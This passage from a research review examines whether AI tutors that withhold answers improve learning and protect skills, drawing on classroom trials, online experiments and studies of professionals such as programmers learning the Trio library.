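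The most striking gain comes from Harvard, where Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught undergraduates one physics lesson in an active-learning class and another through an AI tutor designed for the course. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises the result as roughly a doubling of learning gains on a test immediately after the lesson. The class was well designed, so poor teaching does not explain the gain. The tutor was also carefully prepared. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the team wrote detailed prompts containing the course material, refined them, and checked the quality of the tutor's feedback in advance. KQED reported that staff scheduled the "at-home" sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the result does not show that students would use the tutor without being told to. The lessons differed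 in so many ways that the trial cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from holding back answers.

Pupils in Turkey lost from unrestricted AI while these students gained, probably because the Turkish pupils' assistant could do exactly what the exam later measured. It solved the practice problems for them, and they then had to solve similar ones on the exam. The Berlin students had no exercises to hand over, so those who used the tutor generally asked about the text. Contractor and Reyes's students could hand over some of their writing, but this gave them more time to learn about the topic, and the tests measured their knowledge of it.

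If that is right, withholding answers matters most when the assistant can do the work that the person needs to stay good at. Professionals who supervise AI are usually in that position. A lawyer whose AI assistant drafts contracts loses practice at drafting, even if she learns a lot of law from its explanations.

### Guided steps compared with worked solutions

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison between holding back a solution and showing it. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, took one lesson on NUMI, a mathematics program with short videos and exercises. Half the pupils had NUMI's AI tutor. The rest used the same program without AI and saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake.

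After a pupil's first mistake, the tutor led them through the solution step by step. After later mistakes, it alternated between guiding them this way and letting them review the solution, so it did not withhold everything. Pupils could also ask for help getting started, and then had to choose between a correct first step and a plausible wrong one.

The researchers suspected that pupils would pay little attention to this help if they could move on after a mistake, so they required half of the pupils in each group, again chosen at random, to answer three questions in a row correctly before continuing.

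During the lesson, the tutor slowed pupils down but helped them recover from mistakes. Among those who needed three correct answers in a row, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. That left less time for later exercises in a class period of about fifty minutes.

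About a week later, the pupils took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic other pupils had practised. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered the test question that matched the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had seen worked solutions (p = 0.065). The two groups scored almost the same on the corresponding question about the other topic. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor made almost no difference to retention.

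A gain of three points is small, and Oreopoulos and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They focus on the first exercise because nearly all pupils reached it, but it was one of several outcomes, and results for the whole test were less clear. But practising the first exercise itself raised scores on the matching question by only about four points. NUMI's website also ran slowly early in the week, which probably hampered the tutor more than it did the worked solutions.

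The comparison was also demanding, because a pupil who gets a question wrong, studies the solution and tries a similar question is doing roughly what Sweller and Cooper's algebra students did. A tutor that does slightly better than worked solutions may therefore be more useful than one that does much better than a textbook.

Success during practice can also be misleading. Among pupils without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who got three consecutive correct answers on the first exercise by 29 percentage points but did not raise their scores a week later. An employer who certified staff for completing exercises in a learning mode could likewise mistake success in practice for lasting skill.

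### Pupils who seldom used the tutor

Hints only help people who read and respond to them. In the same county, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools over two school years. They randomly assigned some grades to spend their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor asks guiding questions and does not supply answers. In the other grades, the usual sessions continued, combining teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software.

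The main outcome was the district's general mathematics test, which pupils take three times a year. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than the others, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This is better evidence of lasting benefit than a quiz at the end of a lesson, but the Khan Academy exercises alone, without the AI tutor, could account for the whole gain. Pupils gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor found an average of about 0.005 per hour, rising to 0.009 in classrooms that used their practice time efficiently.

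Message records from the second year show that pupils made little use of Khanmigo. Of 563 pupils, 96% tried it at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reported that many pupils tried to persuade the tutor to give them the answer. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo.

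Oreopoulos and Low did not test a version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so they could not show whether pupils would have used one more, or learned more from it. A news column listed by EdWorkingPapers, which published the study, nevertheless describes pupils as having largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. In Turkey, pupils sent more messages to the hint-giving tutor than to the unrestricted assistant, and the number grew over the four sessions. This counts against the idea that withholding answers puts pupils off, including a suggestion by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues that the Turkish tutor may have failed to add learning because pupils lost interest when it refused to give answers.

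The Turkish pupils had stronger reasons to persist than the Khanmigo pupils, because their practice scores counted towards their grades and they would face similar problems in an exam within the hour. A professional using a learning mode would usually be closer to the Khanmigo pupils, with help always available and no immediate penalty for ignoring it.

### Supervised tutoring in British schools

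*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. The pupils used Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British schools use. When a pupil got the first question of a study unit wrong, the platform offered help without the pupil having to ask, either by showing a pre-written hint or by opening a chat. The chat was with either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

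The pupils then tried the same question again. Of those helped by LearnLM, 93% got it right, compared with 91% of those helped by a human tutor and 65% of those given a pre-written hint. The first question of the next unit was a harder test, because it covered a new topic that built on the previous unit. Pupils answered it correctly 66% of the time after help from LearnLM, 61% after help from a human tutor and 56% after a pre-written hint.

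The result is strong evidence that LearnLM with a supervisor helped more than a pre-written hint. Its advantage over human tutors is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers regard the next unit as their best test of lasting learning, but they set no fixed delay before it, so a pupil could reach it soon after receiving help. The trial compared ways of helping pupils find an answer. It did not test whether withholding answers works better than giving them, because no group was simply given the answer.

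Withholding answers can frustrate pupils, as the supervising tutors' edits show. Tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's drafts without changes, and 44% of their edits to the rest adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described LearnLM asking pupils to explain an answer they had already worked out when they just wanted to move on. This fits the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can hinder more advanced learners. In the trial, a tutor could cut the questioning short, but users of commercial learning modes usually have no one to do this.

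### Whether withholding caused the gains

To isolate the effect of withholding answers, researchers would have to give two groups the same amount of time and tutors that use the same model, have the same correct solutions and explain equally well, but let only one group see the answer. None of these trials did exactly that. The table lists what else could explain each result.

| Trial | Comparison | Test | Differences besides withholding |
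|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | An assistant that gives answers; books and notes | Similar problems in the same session | The tutor had correct solutions and teachers' notes |
| Harvard | An active-learning class | Immediately after the lesson | A different way of teaching, with specially prepared explanations |
| Berlin | The same tutor without a wait; textbook only | Multiple-choice questions straight afterwards | Students who waited had less time with the tutor |
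| Hamilton County, NUMI | The same program with worked solutions | Short test about a week later | The tutor gave interactive explanations, and pupils completed fewer exercises |
| Hamilton County, Khanmigo | Usual remedial sessions | General mathematics test each term | Different exercises and more structured practice |
| British schools | Pre-written hints; human tutors | First question of the next unit | A person checked the AI's messages, and no group simply got the answer |

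The NUMI trial comes closest to isolating the effect of withholding answers. Both groups had correct solutions, the same exercises and the same class period, so better information or a longer lesson cannot explain the tutor's small advantage. But the tutor also explained individual steps, which may have helped as much as the withholding did. In the Turkish trial, the hint-giving tutor and the unrestricted assistant differed in their answer keys, and pupils also spent 13% more time with the tutor.

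Even in a well-controlled trial, an AI tutor can improve students' scores for reasons other than withholding answers. In a later experiment, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung gave two groups of students the same AI tutor, with the same policy on answers, but adapted the order of the practice questions to each student in one group. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Bastani says that this group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, roughly twice the yearly gain in the Khanmigo trial.

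The trials are a reason for schools not to give pupils an assistant that does their exercises for them. They are much weaker evidence that pupils who receive hints will learn more than pupils who practise without AI.

None of the trials tested whether pupils could find errors in finished work. The Turkish practice sessions came close, though not by design, because the unrestricted assistant gave wrong answers about half the time and pupils had good reason to check them. Many copied the answers anyway. Bastani and colleagues suggest that these pupils either could not detect the errors or were unwilling to make the effort to look. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor did not see the same wrong answers, so the trial cannot show whether hints would have made them better at checking. NUMI's help with getting started gave pupils some practice at telling a correct step from a plausible mistake, but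 the test a week later did not measure that skill.

The 17 experienced teachers who supervised LearnLM as tutors checked each draft message before a pupil saw it. The researchers interviewed five of them, and three said they had learned from the way LearnLM asked questions. After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors. This review could not show how many errors they had missed, because it excluded messages they had approved unchanged.

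## Online experiments on effort, hints and giving up

The classroom trials mostly tested people who were learning something for the first time. Online experiments usually recruit adults, many of whom learned the material long ago and have half forgotten it. These adults are a little more like professionals whose skills may be fading, although the tasks last minutes and nobody's job depends on them.

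### A quarter of an hour with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that offers small payments for taking part in research. In the first, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems, starting with sums as easy as 3/5 + 1/4. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The researchers then removed the sidebar, and everyone worked on the last three problems without help. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

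On those last three problems, people who had practised with GPT-5 solved 57% and people who had practised alone solved 74%. Much of that gap may come from which participants the researchers excluded. To leave out people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone with no grasp of fractions could reach three by copying from GPT-5, but not by working alone. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it. The researchers therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with roughly the best three quarters of the other group, which would have made AI look harmful even if it had no effect.

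Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed an attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the group without AI. The group without AI also got a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), and a similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems.

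The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions like those in American college admissions tests. The table shows how people did in each experiment after they lost access to the AI.

| Experiment | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice alone | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
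| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), so the best-controlled test with fractions gives only weak support to the claim that AI makes people give up. The reading experiment gives stronger support but was much smaller, with 168 people after exclusions.

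Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved, and in all three experiments the extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in solving. Someone who skips a problem may still know how to divide fractions, so the experiments partly measured willingness as well as skill, and oversight needs both. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder than before, but they did not test this explanation.

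The reading questions were also the closest these experiments came to checking someone else's work. Each question paired two short texts and asked how one text's author would respond to the other. In one question, the first text presents self-healing Roman concrete as a path to longer-lasting highway bridges. The right answer is that this is too optimistic, because the second text explains that the chemistry seems to need seawater. Reviewers also have to notice when a claim goes further than its evidence, but they have to do so without being given four possible objections to choose from.

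### The people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked everyone in the AI group how they had used GPT-5. Most (61%) had mainly wanted answers, 27% had wanted hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who wanted answers solved 65% of the test problems, while those who wanted hints solved 76% and skipped less often.

The researchers randomly assigned only access to GPT-5, and participants chose how to use it, so the results don't establish that hints protect people. People who ask for a hint when they could have the answer may be more interested in fractions, or more stubborn, and would perhaps have done better whatever the assistant gave them. The groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a weak measure of how someone will cope with harder ones.

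The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, against 77% for the comparison group, although both groups had practised without AI. Leaving an assistant unused is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that the pretest missed. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI, as in the Turkish trial. So even taken at face value, the figures would not show that hints are better than ordinary practice.

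A proper test would randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints. Liu and colleagues leave that to future work. They think Socratic assistants, which teach by asking questions, might help a little, but that people will still be tempted to use an AI that does the work for them.

### Feedback instead of refusal

Maier and colleagues left the answers available and tried to make people want fewer of them. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more alone. One group had no AI, and the others had an assistant that explained the method by default but gave the full answer when explicitly asked.

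Some of these people saw a short note after each problem. It described how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time, but it never included an instruction to ask for less help. Others earned ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both the notes and the points, and one group got neither.

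The notes roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem alone by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The points had no reliable effect on either outcome. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratios come from a statistical model of individual behaviour. The notes' effects look smaller in the plain averages. People who saw the notes asked for the full answer on about one problem in nine instead of one in six, and they solved five or six percentage points more of the test problems.

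The evidence for the notes is weaker than the odds ratios suggest. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had committed to it in advance, but both results would just miss the usual significance threshold in two-sided tests. The notes also gave no clear advantage over having no AI. People who saw only the notes solved 67% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised alone.

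The notes seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. About 38% of people asked for a full answer at least once, whether or not they saw the notes. But after getting one full answer, people without notes asked for the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with notes. The points apparently discouraged use of the assistant in general. People who could earn more by not using it sought help on about a quarter fewer problems, but when they did seek help, they still usually wanted the whole answer. An employer who rewarded staff for using less AI might get the same result, with staff copying less but also missing some useful explanations.

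Nobody knows whether such notes would keep working. Ten in one session are a novelty, but people who see one after every case for a year may start dismissing them unread, as they do other notices.

The group with the plain assistant solved 62% of the test problems, which was not reliably worse than the 65% for people without AI, although Liu and colleagues had found a clear loss with similar problems. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer explains the difference. Fewer than 40% of the people with their plain assistant ever asked for one, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' participants had used GPT-5 mainly for answers. If Maier and colleagues are right, a very mild form of withholding that even a busy professional would accept may prevent much of the harm. But they had also told people beforehand that the test would measure what they could do without AI, which gave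 them a good reason to practise that few people have at work.

### Putting a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and the end. During the 20 minutes in between, two of the three groups could click for help, and each click revealed the correct place of one object. A click cost about one and a half cents of a person's bonus in one group and almost three cents in the other.

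People who paid the lower price clicked 6.7 times on average, twice as often as those who paid the higher price (3.3). They also improved least. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for the group that paid more and 1.95 for the group without help.

The evidence for this ordering is weak, though it is what one would expect if easy help displaces practice. The researchers tested only for differences in the predicted direction, and accepted those that would arise by chance in up to one experiment in ten. About 40% of the people who could click for help never did. All three groups were equally accurate in the final puzzles, but the group that had paid less for help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group that had paid more and 92 for the group without help.

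Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle working alone before their first click improved more. The number of clicks did not predict improvement once the researchers allowed for initial ability. This fits the advice to try first and ask later. But the researchers did not make anyone wait, and patient people may both hold off asking and learn faster. The finding about people who asked GPT-5 for hints has the same weakness.

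### Explanations without a recommendation

An assistant can hold back the solution to a fraction problem or puzzle step by step. In much professional work, people choose between options, and the assistant recommends one with reasons. It can withhold the recommendation and still give the reasons.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about food. Participants, some paid and some unpaid, saw two meals and had to say which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

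Each of the three experiments tested one form of AI help on some facts. On other facts, the same people answered without AI and then found out whether they were right, with or without an explanation. The table shows how much people improved, as a share of the maximum possible improvement.

| AI help | With the AI help | No AI, told only whether they were right | No AI, told whether they were right and why |
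|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's decisions while it was available. But when the AI recommended a meal, people learned no more than if they had only been told whether they were right or wrong, even though the AI also showed an explanation. When it gave only the explanation, they learned much more, and a repeat of that experiment with new volunteers had the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people given a recommendation can act on it without working through the reasons.

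The middle row doesn't fit well with the prediction that showing the answer after an attempt works best. These people attempted an answer and then saw a correct recommendation with an explanation, yet they learned nothing extra. The last column suggests why. People who answered without AI and then read the same explanation learned a good deal, but they were also told whether they had been right. The AI's recommendation came with a warning that it might be wrong, and people weren't told whether it was. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study a verdict on their own answer more closely than optional advice. If so, revealing the answer after an attempt works in a classroom partly because students can trust the answer. A doctor who enters a diagnosis and then sees the software's gets only a second opinion, and may wait months to learn which was right.

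These experiments are encouraging for the idea of presenting evidence without a conclusion, but the AI withheld very little. Once people know that avocados are fatty, the choice between a meal with avocado and one without is easy. The AI was always correct, the final question came within a few minutes of its help, and no experiment compared the different kinds of AI help directly. On-screen arrows drew attention to the explanation when it appeared alone, and to the recommended meal otherwise. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from explanations alone than people who do not.

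Better explanations may make withholding answers unnecessary. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. For one character, a 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists the benefits of pilates for someone like her. The contrastive explanation states that many people would pick resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely mistake from choices other people had made without help.

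After 14 such decisions, everyone made five more without AI. People who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had never had AI help. So people can learn from an AI that gives its recommendation at once. Another group had to make their own choice first, a form of cognitive forcing, and then saw the AI's suggestion and how it differed from theirs. They scored 43%, which was not reliably different from the score of either group that saw the suggestion first, and they felt less competent than those groups did.

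Most of the assistants in these experiments made no mistakes, but this one was wrong in about two of every seven decisions. People followed its wrong advice 58% of the time, regardless of which explanation they saw or whether they chose first. On those questions, people with AI help found the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. The contrastive explanations therefore taught people something without making them better at resisting bad advice. However, the researchers counted these mistakes during practice, while people were still learning, and did not test afterwards whether those who had learned most could tell when the AI was wrong.

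### Users who get round the limits, and users who lose heart

Experimenters can keep people on one screen, but teachers and employers seldom can. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave the students in a large introductory programming course an assistant that would not write code for them unless they pressed a "See Solution" button. Of 885 students, half pressed it at least once in three short tasks, and 14% pressed it in all three.

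The instructors had told everyone that they were welcome to use the button, so using it was not cheating. Some students mentioned curiosity, unsurprisingly, since the first task instructed them to ask the assistant for the code, which it would then decline to give. Others mentioned time pressure, but half of the students who started on the last day used the button, about the same proportion as on most other days.

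The students who pressed the button every time averaged 66% in supervised exams, while the rest averaged 72% or 73%. The button may not have lowered anyone's marks, since weaker students may have needed the solution more often. Kapoor and colleagues built it partly because they suspected that strict limits drive students to ChatGPT, where teachers can't see what they do. The experiment did not measure how many students used ChatGPT anyway. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) supports the suspicion with an instructor's account of only about fifteen students. The instructor found a custom tutor that asked questions excellent for students willing to engage with it but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was two browser tabs away.

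People who keep using a restricted assistant may still dislike it. Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly gave 132 programming students one of four assistants. The one that taught by asking questions, and could see both the problem and the student's code, got the worst ratings. Students felt it gave them less support in finishing the task. These ratings are quite good evidence that people will turn such an assistant off if they can. Because learners judge their own progress badly, the ratings are poor evidence that the students learned less.

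Withholding answers may harm weaker learners as well as annoy them. Maier and colleagues warn that it can discourage these learners and make them more dependent, drawing on *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI writing support in school English lessons. For example, a pupil who can't form a sentence in English might get a hint, be unable to use it, and have to ask again, when a full example might have let her write the next sentence alone. Junior staff who never learned the basics of their job could get stuck in the same way.

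Across these experiments, the people most at risk of losing a skill tend to do the least to keep it. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who doubted their ability or disliked hard thinking asked for more full answers and did worse on the test. An optional learning mode will probably attract those who need it least. The notes may be an exception, because everyone in the relevant groups saw them, and Maier and colleagues found no sign that they worked better for confident or thoughtful people.

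### From minutes to years

These experiments have an advantage over records of people at work because they assign participants at random. If two well-matched groups differ afterwards, the assistant is probably the reason. The experiments are therefore a good way to test whether a feature such as a note or a missing recommendation changes what people do, and whether its effects begin in the first session.

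These experiments are a bad way to find out how large the effects become over time. The six-point loss from one session with GPT-5 can't keep adding up at the same rate, because somebody who started at 77% would then solve nothing after 13 sessions. The loss might also disappear within hours. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after they lost access to the AI, and Maier and colleagues didn't run a later test either.

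It isn't clear that anyone lost a skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment every group improved, but those who could get help easily improved less. The same could be true in the fractions experiment. Adults who practised alone revised on eleven or twelve problems, while many of those with GPT-5 did very little revision. On the Bjorks' theory, this missed revision could produce the whole gap without any loss of stored knowledge. Deskilling in a professional who uses AI all day would presumably begin with missed practice of this kind, but we can't tell from a quarter-hour experiment whether she would become unsafe after six months or ten years.

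The stakes also differ, and it is hard to know whether professionals would make more or less effort than the volunteers did. Liu and colleagues' volunteers earned the same whatever they answered, so skipping a tedious sum was sensible. An engineer who signs off a bridge could lose their licence. Gajos and Mamykina accept that experts making serious decisions may engage more deeply with an AI's reasons than their volunteers did. But the volunteers had set the time aside, while the engineer may have forty other drawings to check.

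Finally, the AI helpers in these experiments made mistakes either too rarely or too often for studying oversight. GPT-5 had access to the correct solutions, and the helpers for puzzles and food questions were always right, so trusting them was not a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues' participants got bad advice every few minutes. Someone who supervises a good system for years may see hundreds of correct outputs in a row and then a wrong one that looks just like them.

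## Experiments with working professionals

In several experiments, working professionals used an AI assistant and later took a test without it. None of the assistants withheld answers, so the results show how much ordinary AI help harms professional skills. Withholding answers could prevent at most that much harm.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that counted off the seconds while other parts of the program ran, and code that fetched a set of records, some of which might be missing. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone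 then took a quiz without AI. Shen did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

The researchers chose the questions with oversight in mind. Debugging questions asked people to find and explain a fault, which a supervisor has to do when AI-written code goes wrong. Code-reading questions asked what a piece of code does, since people need to know that before they approve it. Conceptual questions covered the ideas behind Trio, which help a reviewer judge whether an AI has used the library properly. The quiz left out code writing because a programmer can fix a syntax error by quickly searching or asking an AI.

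One debugging question showed code with a faulty "nursery", Trio's name for the block that starts and supervises simultaneous tasks. Questions like this are closer to verification than the exams in the classroom trials were, but they are easier than reviewing code at work, where nobody tells the reviewer that the code has a fault.

Anthropic reports that people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The reported effect was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), which would put a typical AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. With only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

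The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on code reading, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that people without AI learned to debug by making mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the AI group, and some of those errors forced people to work out how Trio handles waiting tasks.

The AI users saved only about two minutes out of 25, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.391). But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

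Anthropic's summary describes the participants as "mostly junior", but according to the paper's table, 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. Most (38) had already used asyncio, a better-known Python library for the same kind of programming. At every level of experience, people without AI scored higher on average. Long programming experience evidently did not make up for letting the assistant do the new part. Because nobody in the experiment had used Trio before, this is evidence of never-skilling (failing to learn a new skill) among experienced programmers, and it leaves open whether AI erodes skills they already have.

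### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
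| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions worked much as they would have with an answer-withholding assistant: they got explanations but no code, and they fixed their own errors. Their score of 65%, often read as a sign that this way of working protects skill, was roughly what people scored with no AI. Similarly, the Turkish pupils given hints did about as well as classmates who had only books. The best score came from two people who had the AI write everything and then questioned it about the result, so the table, taken at face value, suggests that it is better to give the answer and discuss it.

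The groups are too small for the result to be reliable. The reported effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. An average of seven scores could easily be off by 15 points in either direction, and an average of two by nearly 30.

People also chose how they worked, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz, so they may have been struggling before they asked. Anthropic accepts that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

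In the recordings, nine people pasted the AI's code into their file, and another nine typed it out by hand. Typing took much longer, but the two groups scored about the same on the quiz. People also chose their own method here, but the result agrees with the memory experiments in which harder tasks taught no more than easier ones.

### What critics say about the Trio experiment

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, argues that AI saved time but the people who retyped code obscured this in the results. He calculates that without those people, AI users were 25% faster. He also wonders why an Anthropic-backed study used GPT-4o when the company had much better models. A stronger model might have saved more time, but it would not obviously have taught people more. Shen and Tamkin expect people who use agents to learn even less, because agents do the work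 without a conversation, and composing a question takes some thought.

Goedecke's more interesting objection is that an engineer who learns less from each task may do more tasks. If she learned three quarters as much per task, she would have to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. The AI users in the experiment were far too slow for that, but someone using a current agent might be fast enough. Whether the extra tasks would teach her anything depends on how much of the code she reads.

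The newsletter Engineer's Codex objects that the quiz favoured people who had worked without AI, because it tested what they had practised and left out writing code, where AI helps most. This would be a serious flaw in a productivity study, but it matters less for oversight because reviewers need the skills the quiz tested. The newsletter also points out that the quiz came straight after a 35-minute exercise, with no follow-up a week or a month later, so it measured what people had absorbed from a tutorial.

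A study of 55 programming students suggests that such a gap can last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI scored 41% on a quiz at the end of the session, compared with 53% for those who had not. Two days later, both groups had forgotten very little, scoring 39% and 52%.

The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could. Some AI users said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and one reported getting "lazy". Employees who expect to use a library for the next two years might ask more questions.

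The loss in the Trio experiment is large compared with the results of similar research on students. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. In exams that allowed AI, students who had it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those without it. In exams that barred AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. On average, then, students who learn to program with AI seem to program about as well without it as other students do, though the interval includes moderate harm.

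That average covers many kinds of AI help, and six of the ten studies did not assign students at random. The search for studies ended in December 2025, just before the Trio experiment came out. It also targeted studies of students, novices and juniors, so the result is not evidence about experienced programmers.

### Workers who lost access to AI

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group work that normally goes to data scientists. The 487 people in the main analysis each attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. Half had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a short training session on how to use it. The others had a session on using Google and programmers' websites. On a task that involved writing code to clean and combine two datasets, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others and came close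 to the firm's data scientists.

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame whose added strength disappears when a person takes it off. The programmers who used AI to learn Trio, by contrast, did worse than those who learned it without AI. But the consultants' test was crude. One question asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants presumably knew already.

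The consultants also estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer certain questions correctly. After the tasks, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the other group that the model could answer four questions it got wrong. One was about the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. This may be the more worrying result for oversight, because people decide where to look for mistakes partly by guessing where the AI is weak. Several hours with ChatGPT made these consultants worse at guessing, although the training session may have contributed to their optimism.

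Experiments on writing have had conflicting results. In a 2025 paper, *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues had people write texts such as a performance review or a welcoming email. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary, AI improved the writing, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that people did alone. By contrast, Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who had practised writing with AI did better on a writing test a day later.

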